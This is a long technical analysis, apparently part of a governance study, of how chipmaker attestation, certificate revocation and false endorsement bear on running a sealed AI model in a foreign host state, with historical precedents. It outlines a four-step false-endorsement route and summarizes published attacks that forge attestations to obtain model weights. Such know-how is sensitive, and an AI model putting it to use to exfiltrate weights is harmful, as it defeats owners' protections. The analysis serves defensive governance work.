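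The assumption that no server keeps the key also matters. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes two ways to supply a key for stored data. A third party can release it after attestation, or the TEE hardware can bind it to one machine. ANSSI expects the first method to be more common in clouds because it lets software move between machines. The second is called sealing. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, notes that sealing keys exist only inside the hardware and take considerable effort to extract.

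A server with a sealed key could restart without a broker's approval, and a chipmaker's refusal would not stop it. The loader would still have to check the GPU by itself before sending it any weights. The model owner would give up the chance to refuse each restart. A key bound to one machine is also useless once that machine breaks.

### Who can overrule a revocation

A revocation has no effect on a verifier that ignores it, so the chipmaker's power depends on who runs the verifier. If the host ran it, the host could keep accepting its own machines indefinitely. No model owner would agree to that, because the host could also accept a fake machine and obtain the model's decryption key. If the chipmaker runs the verifier as an online service, its refusal holds until someone sets up another verifier. A model owner that runs its own verifier can overrule the chipmaker. A neutral broker can do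 so only if its rules allow it.

On this view, a chipmaker has little cutoff power of its own as long as the model owner wants to continue. But the owner has to judge why the chipmaker revoked the certificate, and a signed revocation contains little evidence about that. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the company's attestation results include a field for the reason and a warning if the certificate is on hold, a status that an issuer can later lift. However, Nvidia supplies the reason itself, and a company acting under a government order could cite security or give no reason.

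Ignoring a genuine revocation can expose a model's weights. In November 2025, Intel responded to the TEE.fail attack by updating its revocation lists and asking verifiers to download them. Academic researchers had built a bot that used a genuine Intel key to produce fake attestations. Intel warned that a sample checking tool supplied with the bot used an old stored list and would keep accepting the fakes. A key broker using the same old list could have sent the key for a model's weights to a program running outside a TEE.

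In that case the researchers had published their work, so outsiders could see that the revocation had a technical cause. Outsiders can often check the cause of a broad revocation. If Nvidia revokes a driver version because of a flaw, other customers are affected and independent researchers can look for the flaw. It is much harder to check why one server's certificate was revoked. Such a revocation would normally imply that somebody had extracted the server's key, and the host's own staff are the people with physical access. The host would deny that the key had been extracted, whether or not it had. A verifier would therefore have the least evidence about the kind of revocation that suits a political cutoff.

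The two mistakes also harm different parties. If the verifier accepts a political revocation, the host loses access, which the parties can later restore. If it ignores a security revocation, the owner may lose the weights, and nobody can recall a copied file. Suppose a leak would do 20 times as much harm as the lost access, and ignoring a genuine security revocation would certainly cause one. Ignoring a revocation would then make sense only if the probability that it had no security cause were above about 95%. An owner that gives little weight to the host's losses would want a higher threshold.

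Overriding a missing patch is more routine than overriding a revocation. Intel says customers may need to accept an out-of-date patch status, within well-defined limits, to keep their businesses running. It has also warned that marking machines out of date immediately could deny service to a large percentage of users. A verifier that makes such an exception can identify the missing patch and look up the flaw, whereas a revocation provides much less information.

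But accepting old data has its own risks. In *Act now*, Beekman (2025) described a problem in Intel's system that his company, Fortanix, had reported. Intel allows several versions of its patch-level data to be valid at once. These versions used to be at most six weeks apart, but after a security update in November 2024, Intel planned to keep an older version valid for 12 months. An operator could give that version to a verifier and leave its machines unpatched for a year without the software's owner noticing. In April 2025, Intel began publishing signed version numbers that let verifiers spot the older data. A model owner that deliberately accepts old data reopens a similar gap for the operator, the party it is hiding the weights from.

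### A verifier with a one-week override

The security company Anjuna has handled this dilemma in the Anjuna Policy Manager, a combined verifier and key store that it sells. According to Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration*, the Policy Manager checks AMD's revocation list every time an AMD machine attests. If it has no current list and cannot fetch one, it rejects the machine. By default, a stored list expires after 24 hours, but the operator can switch this limit off and rely on the date by which AMD says it will publish the next list.

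The product also works without an internet connection. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* tells operators to store the chip's certificates on the server beforehand and to load revocation lists into the verifier by hand. The verifier rejects a list if it is not signed by AMD's root key, is older than the list already loaded, or has passed its next-update date. AMD could therefore stop machines that use this product by no longer publishing lists, even though the chips' certificates last seven years.

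In an emergency, an operator can suspend the revocation check for up to 168 hours (one week) at a time. The verifier still checks the other signatures and logs a warning at every attestation. Anjuna says that this is not meant as a permanent setting, but an operator who repeats the command before each week ends could keep the check off indefinitely.

The cap is useful because it requires a person to renew the decision and leaves a record, but it does not settle who that person should be. If the model owner operates the verifier, the host needs the owner to renew the exception every week, and a government that wants to stop the model can press the owner to let the exception lapse. If the host operates the verifier, it can suspend the check even after a genuine revocation. A neutral broker could use the week to look for evidence of a flaw, but the parties would have to agree in advance on what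 counts as evidence and what happens if the week ends without an answer.

### Vouching for a false machine

The root key can also do the reverse of revocation. Whoever controls it can make a verifier accept a machine that has no TEE, and can obtain the weights as a result. This is false endorsement, and it would work as follows:

1. The attacker creates a signing key on an ordinary computer, and the chipmaker issues a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
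2. A program on that computer writes an attestation containing the fingerprints of the loader that the owner has approved, together with a fresh public key of its own.
3. The verifier follows the signatures up to the chipmaker's root, finds nothing wrong and accepts the machine.
4. The key broker encrypts the weights' key for the attacker's program, which opens it and decrypts a copy of the weight files.

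A machine with an Intel or AMD processor and Nvidia GPUs has two roots of trust, but one false certificate could be enough to expose the weights. A false processor could connect to a genuine GPU, pass on the GPU's genuine report and read the key when it arrived, or a genuine processor could send the weights to a false GPU. One company's signature therefore gives little protection against a false certificate from the other, unless the broker also releases the key only to particular machines, identified in a way that the attacker cannot copy.

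*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on auditing AI models confidentially, notes that the chipmaker's lowest-level firmware is identical for every user, so an operator cannot use it to target one victim. A false certificate lacks this safeguard, because the chipmaker could issue just one and show it to a single broker. The paper's guarantee depends on users trusting that the cloud provider and the manufacturer have too little incentive to collude.

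ANSSI lists the manufacturer, its suppliers and anyone powerful enough to coerce them among the possible attackers, and says that confidential computing does not protect against them.

Unlike a cutoff, which harms the host, a false endorsement harms the model owner and is harder to detect. A revocation has to reach verifiers to have any effect, but a false certificate looks like any other, and the owner might notice only an unexpected entry in the broker's records.

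If a model owner accepted certificates from a root that the host controls, the host could keep its machines running whatever the chipmaker did, but it could also certify a fake machine and take the model's weights. Proposals to share endorsement among several parties have to prevent both a cutoff by the chipmaker and theft by the host.

### Whether spare parts matter more

A sceptic could say the focus on certificates is misplaced, because a state that depends on foreign chips can lose its AI capacity without any revocation. The F-35 fighter is a useful comparison. Amid rumours that the United States could switch off exported F-35s, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense (2025) that the aircraft had no electronic kill switch. But she said it "would quickly be hobbled" if the US withheld maintenance, spare parts and access to its computer networks.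 Many of the F-35's electronic components are sealed and have to go back to designated facilities for maintenance, according to The War Zone's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*.

theCUBE Research's *The Sovereignty Litmus Test* applies much the same reasoning to AI. Its author argues that confidential computing controls who can see data but not who can switch a system off or embargo its hardware. The recommended remedy is to run models with public weights on infrastructure that the state controls. The author discloses that their own firm builds such systems, but the distinction between secrecy and continued access is sound.

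Refusing attestation would shut down servers much faster than a parts embargo. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering AI services after hardware failures, cites an IBM report of failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If the 1,000 servers failed at that rate and none could be repaired, between 857 and 941 would still be running after three months, and between 540 and 785 after a year. In the original illustration, refusing attestation left 223 running after 90 days and two after a year. The comparison overstates the harm from a parts embargo, since a host could fix some faults itself.

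A host can also stock up on hardware. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error data from a large AI system to project that such systems need 5–20% spare capacity. A host preparing for an embargo would need more, because failed parts would not return from repair, but it could buy the spares before any dispute began. Spare Intel servers would also need their certificates in advance.

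The objection becomes stronger over several years. A verifier can overrule a revocation by changing its rules, but it cannot repair a broken GPU or supply a newer one. A host with ageing chips would run new models slowly and expensively, if it could run them at all. For a state that mainly fears falling behind, access to new chips matters more than attestation.

For a state that fears a sudden cutoff, attestation matters more than the supply of parts, and it creates a dependence the state would not otherwise have. An embargo on parts would do equal harm to a neighbour running a public-weight model on the same servers, but the neighbour could ignore any revoked certificates. Attestation also makes an embargo harder to evade. A host that bought GPUs through an intermediary could run public models on them immediately, but to run the sealed model, each GPU would have to present a certificate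 that identifies it. Under the usual rules, the verifier would check with Nvidia that the certificate was still valid.

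## Cases where trust was withdrawn

Intel once decided which sealed programs could run on its chips. It has since closed an attestation service and revoked a key that researchers had used to fake attestations. Its published reasons were commercial or technical. The nearest precedent for a political cutoff comes from the web, where an American company revoked the certificates of several Russian banks within a week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Those banks could get certificates from other issuers, but the owner of an Intel server has no alternative because only Intel certifies its processors.

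### Intel's launch list

When Intel introduced SGX in 2015, a finished enclave would run on customers' machines only if Intel had approved its developer. Developers could test an enclave in debug mode without approval, but debug mode does not keep the contents secret. A 2018 guide from Intel set out the route to a real release:

1. The developer signs a commercial licence with Intel.
2. It builds an empty enclave, signs it with the key it will use for the product, and sends Intel the signature file and the key's fingerprint.
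3. Intel adds the key to its list of approved signers and sends an approval letter.
4. The developer ships the product with a copy of the list.
5. Each time a customer's machine resets, it tries to download the current list from Intel. If an enclave's signer is not on the list, the machine aborts the load.

Intel used the licence to screen developers. According to Intel's advice to applicants, they had to describe the program and its purpose, promise not to write malware, and show that they guarded their signing keys with measures such as cameras and background checks. Some screening made sense because an enclave that hides its contents from the computer's owner can also hide a malicious program.

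This gave Intel stronger control than attestation does, because a verifier can ignore a revocation. With the launch list, the customer's own machine would not load the program, and no verifier could override that. Isolated machines had some protection because, if the download failed, they used the copy of the list that came with the product and would have kept accepting a developer whom Intel had since removed.

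Large companies and cloud providers told Intel that they wanted to run their own attestation. Intel responded with Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), the newer scheme in which verifiers check signatures against stored collateral. DCAP requires the processor feature Flexible Launch Control, which lets the machine's owner decide which enclaves may launch. Some servers needed a firmware update to turn on Flexible Launch Control.

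Linux developers disliked the list too. *SGX Upstreaming Story* (Sakkinen, 2019), a set of slides by an Intel engineer on bringing SGX to Linux, sums up the first attempt, in April 2016, with the words "Only Intel blessed enclaves" and a sad face. In November 2020, Sakkinen (2020) told other developers that the proposed Linux driver would not work on processors locked to Intel's root of trust. When one of them raised Intel's licence terms, the kernel developer Lutomirski replied that Linux "wants nothing to do with Intel's developer licensing". Linux now does not restrict who may sign an enclave, according to the Fedora Project, which develops a version of Linux.

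Intel's biggest customers and the developers of a major operating system did not want Intel to decide which enclaves could launch, so Intel gave up that veto. The owner of a newer server can now launch any enclave, but Intel kept control of the certificates, so a remote verifier still relies on Intel to confirm that the server is genuine. The change did not help owners of older processors without Flexible Launch Control.

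### The end of the EPID service

Under SGX's original scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Intel's online service checked every attestation. On 2 April 2025, Intel closed the service to everyone.

Users of Intel's EPID attestation service had more than a year to prepare for its closure. By November 2023, Intel's SGX pages linked to information about the service's future, and in September 2024 Intel restricted access to the version developers used for testing. After the main service closed, existing enclaves could still run, but programs that required an EPID check before releasing secrets could no longer release them.

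Intel recommended that customers move to DCAP or to Trust Authority, its newer online verifier. For many data centres this was a software change. Intel said in 2022 that data-centre customers had already moved away from EPID because the newer scheme gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. Owners of older machines without Flexible Launch Control, which DCAP requires, had to buy new hardware to use DCAP. A newer consumer PC would not work, because Intel had dropped SGX from its consumer processors starting with the 11th generation of Core chips, as Phoronix's *Intel SGX2 Support Coming With Linux 6.0* reported.

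Intel's stated reason was that many of the products that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing life, and it wanted to concentrate on newer ones. A host state could lose an online verifier in the same way, even if the chipmaker had no hostile intent. Before the closing date, the state would need a verifier that works from stored collateral and hardware that supports one.

### Deadlines that Intel moved

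Intel has slowly retired old versions of the online interface that data centres use to fetch certificates and collateral. In late 2022 it told customers that versions 2 and 3 would close. Those versions then began returning a warning in the headers of each reply, where an administrator could easily miss it. Intel's *End of Life Reminder (Oct 31, 2025)* gave a final date about three years after the first notice, and Intel later extended it by six months, to 30 April 2026.

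Operators had to switch to version 4 by a deadline. Any who missed it would have been unable to get new certificates and collateral, but could have kept using stored files until they expired.

Intel had also delayed the date from which verifiers could enforce a set of 2022 security patches through EPID attestation. It did so after feedback from partners and functional problems in some products, according to its *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*. The new target was 18 April 2023 at the latest.

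Each of these deadlines applied to every customer, so a small user benefited when large ones asked for more time. If Intel cut off only one host state, that state would have no large customers asking alongside it, and Intel might need a government's permission to grant it an extension.

Intel expects to stop updating the Windows versions of its SGX and DCAP software by the end of 2026, while the Linux versions continue. A host state planning to run sealed models for many years has reason to choose Linux.

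### Ageing processors and an expiring certificate

Intel sets two retirement dates for each processor, one when regular updates end and a later one when all servicing ends. Each date affects a server's attestation only from the next TCB recovery, when Intel adds a code to the patch-level data for that processor. The code is INTEL-DOC-10000 if updates have ended, or INTEL-DOC-10001 if servicing has ended. Verifiers that use the "early" channel receive the code at that point, and those that use older data may receive it later.

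Such codes give the reason Intel no longer lists a machine as up to date. A verifier can read the code and accept the machine anyway. If the verifier requires a fully patched machine, the host cannot comply, because Intel no longer makes patches for it. A host that expects to keep its servers for a decade should therefore agree with the model owner on how the verifier will treat these codes, ideally before buying the servers.

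An expiry date can also put every Intel machine at risk at once. Intel signs its patch-level data with a key whose certificate was valid for seven years, until 21 May 2025. In *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, a post on Intel's public forum, Kimura asked whether a replacement would arrive in time. Kimura's company, Datachain, had an attestation system that enforced the dates on all its collateral. An Intel moderator replied that Intel had issued a new certificate that day, and Kimura confirmed that it worked.

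Intel may have already planned the renewal, but a customer that depended on it evidently did not know. If Intel had missed the date, strict verifiers everywhere would have rejected working SGX and TDX machines. Kimura also asked which date counts if the signing certificate expires before the data it signed, but nobody in the thread answered. If the certificate's date counts, an isolated host's stored 30-day file could become useless before its printed date.

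### A key revoked for misuse

In November 2025, Intel revoked the key behind the TEE.fail bot, a key that researchers had extracted in a laboratory attack. Intel asked verifiers to check that their revocation list dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, because verifiers using an older copy would still accept the bot's attestations. It offered the new list through versions 2, 3 and 4 of its interface, so customers who had not yet upgraded could get it too.

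Intel gave no advance warning in this case, and a warning would only have given anyone misusing the key more time. Intel also invited people to tell its security team if they suspected malicious use of a genuine key, but its notice did not explain how it judges such reports or how the owner of an accused machine could contest one. Those steps would be the most important part of the procedure for a host state wrongly suspected of extracting a key.

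None of these Intel notices records an attestation key being revoked for political reasons. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a chipmaker can revoke a key without announcing it. The revocation list also contains little detail. An example in APNIC's *What's going on with certificate revocation?* (2022), an article from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, contains serial numbers, dates and brief reason codes such as "Key Compromise". An outsider could not tell from such an entry which country the machine was in or whether a government had asked for the revocation.

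### Russian banks lose their certificates in 2022

Websites use certificates much as chips do. A certificate authority issues them, and the visitor's browser checks them against root certificates that the browser's maker has chosen to trust. There are many certificate authorities, and a site can switch between them.

The revocations began within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 2 March, Miao (2022), in *[Preemptive Strike] Ukraine requests Internet Death Penalty for Russia*, wrote in a mailing-list discussion that the American certificate authority DigiCert had revoked certificates of sanctioned banks the day before. A contributor to another thread, *Russia preparing for MitM*, begun by MCC CS (2022), linked to revoked certificates of VTB, Promsvyazbank and Russia's central bank, which had been issued by Thawte, a DigiCert brand. On 17 March, DigiCert (2022) announced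 that its certificate platform would stop issuing certificates to entities in the affected regions, citing sanctions lists and export controls.

In *Where .ru?*, Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues (2022) identified 107 web domains on American or British sanctions lists and counted the certificates that authorities had issued for them and revoked between January and mid-May.

| Certificate authority | Certificates for sanctioned domains | Revoked | Share revoked |
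|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | about 16,000 | 196 | 1.2% |
| GlobalSign | 905 | 23 | 2.5% |
| DigiCert | 308 | 308 | 100% |
| Sectigo | 164 | 164 | 100% |
| ZeroSSL | 82 | 2 | 2.4% |

DigiCert revoked all of its certificates for sanctioned Russian domains but under 1% of its certificates for Russian domains as a whole, so it was clearly singling out the sanctioned ones. The sanctioned sites may have requested some of the revocations themselves while they tried different certificate authorities, but that is unlikely to explain a rate of 100%.

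Certificate authorities under much the same sanctions behaved very differently. Let's Encrypt, a free American service, continued to issue certificates to Russian sites. Six of the ten largest issuers stopped serving Russian sites entirely, even those under no sanctions. The US Treasury licensed a range of internet services on 22 April, but Jonker and colleagues saw no clear change in issuance in the three weeks of data that followed. A chipmaker might likewise cut off more customers than the law requires, and be slow to restore them once the law allows it.

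The immediate harm to users was small. In March 2022, Geoff Huston's team at APNIC tested whether the Thawte revocations would have any effect by sending browsers to a site with a revoked certificate.

APNIC found that only 21% of about 16.5 million connections over five days came from browsers that checked the certificate's status. Chrome on Android, the most common kind of phone, did not check. Many browsers that did check would still open the page if the authority's server did not respond. A key broker with strict rules would withhold the key in that case, so the same revocation would do more harm to a sealed model than it did to a bank's website.

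### Russia's own root

Russia quickly created its own certificate authority as a substitute. The thread on Russia's plans includes copies of an intermediate certificate from the Ministry of Digital Development, dated 2 March 2022, and a certificate for a VTB site, dated 4 March. According to TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions*, the ministry offered free certificates within five working days, but at first only the Yandex and Atom browsers accepted them.

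Few sites took up the offer. By mid-May, Jonker and colleagues had found only 170 of the ministry's certificates in use, 36 of them on sanctioned domains. Foreign certificates were still easy to get. RU-CENTER, Russia's leading domain registrar, advised customers in sanctioned sectors to buy from GlobalSign, a Japanese-owned certificate authority.

Whoever controls a state's root certificate can vouch for any website, so they could impersonate a foreign email service and read the traffic of people who have installed the certificate. Kazakhstan told its citizens to install such a certificate in 2019, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it, as Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) recounts. A model owner would have a similar reason to reject attestations that end at a host state's own root.

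### Four issuers in seven weeks

The foreign alternatives began to fail in 2026. GlobalSign started revoking Russian companies' certificates at 4:10 a.m. Moscow time on 13 June, according to OpenNET's *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у компаний, находящихся под санкциями*. The head of its Russian subsidiary told partners in a letter that the process would begin that day and be gradual. The Insider's *GlobalSign начал отзывать SSL-сертификаты российских сайтов* reported that T-Bank texted some customers to warn of trouble logging in, and that another bank warned that the old version of its Android app might fail.

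The letter cited new rules from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common standards. OpenNET compared versions of the rules and found that they had included the sanctions check since at least 2022. The Insider added that the explicit ban covers only extended validation certificates, for which the authority also confirms a company's legal status. The stated reason therefore doesn't explain why GlobalSign acted when it did. OpenNET suggested that GlobalSign, which is registered in Belgium, had been relying on an exception to EU sanctions that it or its regulators no longer thought applied.

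The ministry put GlobalSign's share of Russian sites at no more than 5%. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) found GlobalSign certificates on 13.4% of about 165,000 .ru domains, and certificates from the state authority on only 17 domains. Early reports expected 15,000 to 20,000 domains to be affected. By 12 November, certificate authorities had revoked about 11,000 certificates, including 4,830 from GlobalSign, belonging to 1,300 Russian companies, according to RU-CENTER figures in Prime's *GlobalSign планирует новую волну отзыва сертификатов у российских сайтов* (2026). One certificate can cover several domains, so the domain and certificate counts are not directly comparable. RU-CENTER also warned that companies not on any sanctions list could lose their certificates.

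This time users noticed, and Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026) reported in July that people using Chrome, Safari or Edge were getting connection errors and security warnings on some Russian sites. Some mobile apps accept only one particular certificate, and IPinfo noted that these apps stop working until the developer releases an update. A key broker bound to a fixed rule could fail in the same way if nobody has the authority to change it.

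Several large banks moved to HARICA, a Greek academic certificate authority. HARICA at first refused to revoke their certificates, arguing that the certificates identified only a domain and that it was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". On 27 July, Greece's supervisory body appeared to confirm that the disputed certificates had been revoked, and it referred the case to the national sanctions unit. HARICA had resisted for about a month at most. A chipmaker's goodwill might not protect a host state for much longer than that if the chipmaker's own government intervened.

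That month HARICA was also revoking certificates it had issued in breach of its own policy. CESNET told Czech universities and research bodies to replace theirs before 25 July (*Information on HARICA Incidents*, 2026). Counts of HARICA's revocations may therefore include some unrelated to sanctions.

The banks next turned to TrustAsia, a Chinese certificate authority. Mediazona found that by 3 August, Sber, VTB and five others had put certificates from the Russian ministry on their websites. They had gone through four issuers in about seven weeks. T-Bank switched only its older web address and left its main one on Let's Encrypt. For sites using the ministry's certificates, customers had to install the state root certificate by hand or use Yandex Browser, which includes it.

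Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service estimated that a large company might need up to six months and 10 to 50 million roubles to reconfigure its systems, according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers*. The service has an interest in making the damage sound serious. The banks changed their public websites much faster, though internal systems and apps may well take longer.

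The revocations then spread to the Belarusian subsidiary of Sber, a Russian bank. On 20 November, the Italian authority Actalis revoked certificates for nearly two dozen of the subsidiary's domains, according to Kommersant's *Отзывы SSL-сертификатов распространились на сайты российских компаний в СНГ* (2026). The reason code was "privilege withdrawn", which experts usually take to mean sanctions. The subsidiary obtained a certificate from NAVER, a South Korean authority, but lost that one too. Ten days after the first revocation, some of its addresses still failed to open properly in major browsers.

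On 25 November the bank announced a move to new web addresses. Customers kept their passwords, and the Android app continued to work, according to Charter'97's *Belarusian "Sber" Had Its Security Certificates Revoked* (2026). A host state cannot replace a GPU's identity in the same way, because Nvidia burns it into the chip at the factory.

### Intel's downloads in Russia

Intel also restricted Russian customers, though the reports concern drivers and other software, not attestation. According to Russian media cited in Tom's Hardware's *Intel Quietly Resumes Russia Support, Unblocks Software Downloads*, Intel began blocking users at Russian addresses from downloading software on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion. In April it announced that it had suspended all business in Russia.

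Russian journalists could reach the download pages again on 11 January 2023, so the block lasted less than eleven months. Access may have returned earlier, since TechSpot reported that sources dated the change to later in 2022 and that Intel denied making any "recent" changes. Intel said its warranty obligations included access to the downloads, so it treated existing owners differently from new customers even after it stopped doing business in Russia.

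Intel applied the block by location, and Russian users also got around it easily with VPNs, file-sharing networks and copies on forums. The same methods would work for Intel's public patch-level data, but they would work for a server's next certificate only if someone with an Intel access key had requested it for that server.

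## Laboratory tests of whether the hardware keeps weights secret

Between September 2025 and September 2026, academic researchers published four physical attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers. The parts for each attack cost about $1,000 or less. Two of the attacks extracted keys that let the researchers forge Intel attestations, and a third made a genuine Intel server sign a false attestation. A host state with unsupervised access to its servers could therefore probably obtain the weights it had agreed not to see. A model owner that cannot rely on the hardware also needs the chipmaker's revocations more, which affects cutoff power.

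### The host as attacker

Companies mostly use TEEs in rented clouds, where the customer worries about a dishonest administrator and the cloud company's guards keep strangers away from the machines. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay about treaties that restrict AI, Gloria Z (2026) contrasts that administrator with a nation-state that has physical access to the data centre, influence over hardware vendors and an intelligence service. Gloria Z calls physical key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" in that setting. A host state that wanted a model's weights would be in much the same position.

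Time may be the host's greatest advantage. A thief in someone else's data centre has to finish before anyone notices, but a host can report a server as broken and keep it in a workshop for months. It can also practise on identical servers bought separately. The attacks require control of the server's operating system, which the host already has as administrator.

The host also needs to succeed only once, because the encrypted weights are already on its disks and a single released key would decrypt them.

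### Four physical attacks

All four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts sealed data before sending it to memory, but in server TEEs, identical data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The older version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. Intel gave up that protection on servers to raise the amount of sealed memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

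| Attack | Published | Products affected | Cost of parts | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to sealed memory, including reading and writing on SGX |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for signing SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's certified key for a server; on AMD, signing keys from a program in a sealed virtual machine |
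| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 | Control of sealed TDX machines and forged TDX attestations; less on AMD |

DDR5 is the generation of server memory that followed DDR4. The first two attacks worked only on DDR4, so for a few weeks owners of DDR5 servers could think they were safe.

The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps data in SGX enclaves. The network then sent their machine the seed for its shared secrets. A key broker would send the key to a model's weights in much the same way.

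TEE.fail showed that the problem also affects TDX, the Intel technology that would seal a model's loader. Chuang and colleagues took the key from a server that was fully up to date according to Intel's own data, so a verifier that required the latest patches would still have accepted the forgeries. Estimates of the time needed range from three minutes, in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in the Ritual employee's essay, which makes little difference to a host that owns the server.

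The same attack defeated Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. They then ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, outside any TEE while passing Nvidia's checks. This worked because the verifier relied on the processor's report to establish that the software handling the GPU was trustworthy, and that report was false.

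Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost around $170,000. A state could afford that too, so the lower price matters mainly because it suggests that the attack takes less skill. Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could build their device from second-hand equipment. A model owner therefore cannot rely on the host state's intelligence service being weak.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits a different weakness. The processor can check whether memory is encrypted but not whether it is current, so it will accept old data in place of new. The attack device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 attacks had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. After one brief visit to install the device, the attacker can do everything else in software.

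On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues gave their own virtual machine the measurements of a trusted one, and the chip signed a valid attestation for it. This may be the most useful of the four results for a host state, because the false machine could pass as the approved loader and receive the key to the weights. The owner could not detect the theft by watching for the same signing key in two places, because the attack doesn't copy the chip's key.

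### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD do not dispute these findings, but say their TEEs were never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. After Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had stated the limits of its memory encryption. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position and listed 4th and 5th generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations. Both companies made the same argument about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

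The exclusion is defensible for a cloud, where the operator's guards deal with intruders. It is much less helpful to a model owner sending weights to a host state, because the host state is the most likely attacker and also employs the guards. Intel advises those who rely on a server to understand how well it is physically protected, which for the model owner means judging the host state itself.

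Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the memory encryption in current processors through microcode, so owners of existing servers cannot expect a software fix. Intel offers a mode on newer Xeons that checks the integrity of memory, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode would have blocked part of DDRop, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that an attacker could still forge the measurements of its own virtual machine.

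### Attacks through software alone

Even if a model owner could keep the host's staff away from the hardware, software attacks would still be possible. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on the internal connections of AMD processors. It gave a malicious host full access to virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and let it forge attestations. The attack worked every time on AMD's Zen 5 server processors and needed no physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD released firmware updates for three generations of processors. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack that used the same internal connections and also allowed forged attestations.

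*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a third attack, whose damage is harder to undo. It used only software to extract the secret seed from which an AMD Milan-generation processor derives its attestation keys for every firmware version. Whoever holds the seed could presumably compute the keys for newer versions and claim patches that the chip doesn't have. A firmware update might prevent further extractions, but it would not protect a seed that had already been stolen.

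Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists two more cases. In 2024, HyperTheft recovered model weights by exploiting patterns in encrypted memory. In March 2026, the researcher Ermolov extracted a key from the fuses of Intel's Gemini Lake, a low-cost processor for personal computers. A key of this type encrypts the root secrets in every chip of one design. The result therefore does not expose Xeon servers, but a similar extraction from a Xeon would weaken every server using that generation of Xeon.

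### What CENSUS could check on Google Cloud

Even if nobody attacks the hardware, a verifier has to accept some evidence without checking it. The Greek security company CENSUS measured how much in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of Google Cloud machines that combined Intel processors with Nvidia H100 GPUs. CENSUS examined whether a customer could check both chips as one system.

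Intel's service for checking a processor and GPU together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked the two checks itself. Its program first requested an attestation from the processor. The attestation contained the fingerprint of a fresh certificate, and the customer used that certificate to open a protected connection to the same virtual machine. The machine returned the GPU's attestation over that connection, and the customer checked it with Nvidia's service before uploading any work.

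The procedure worked, and CENSUS found that Intel's keys and certificates behaved as documented. How much it could confirm independently varied a great deal.

| Part of the system | What CENSUS could verify | What it had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's signing enclave | It rebuilt the enclave from source code and got a matching fingerprint | That the chip reports fingerprints honestly |
| Operating system | It predicted a key start-up measurement and matched it exactly | Another start-up measurement, which it did not compute in advance |
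| Google's boot firmware | Google's tool reproduced the measurement | What the firmware does, because Google has not published its source code |
| Intel's TDX module, which keeps virtual machines apart | The attestation contained its fingerprint | The module itself, because outsiders had no way to rebuild it |
| GPU | Nvidia's service confirmed its firmware | The driver, which the GPU's report does not cover |

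The processor's attestation has to cover the driver, which is one reason TEE.fail could defeat the GPU's checks by attacking the processor. A host state and a model owner could close some of the other gaps, for example by running their own machines on boot firmware that both had compiled from published source code. They could not replace Intel's TDX module, which sits beneath everything else.

CENSUS also found that Intel can derive each server's private key. An issuer of website certificates normally cannot do this, because the website creates its own key pair and submits only the public half for certification. With a real server's key, Intel could sign an altered attestation and leave the certificate chain intact. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but it would be even harder to detect than a false endorsement made with a newly issued certificate, because the broker's records would show only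 a server it already knew.

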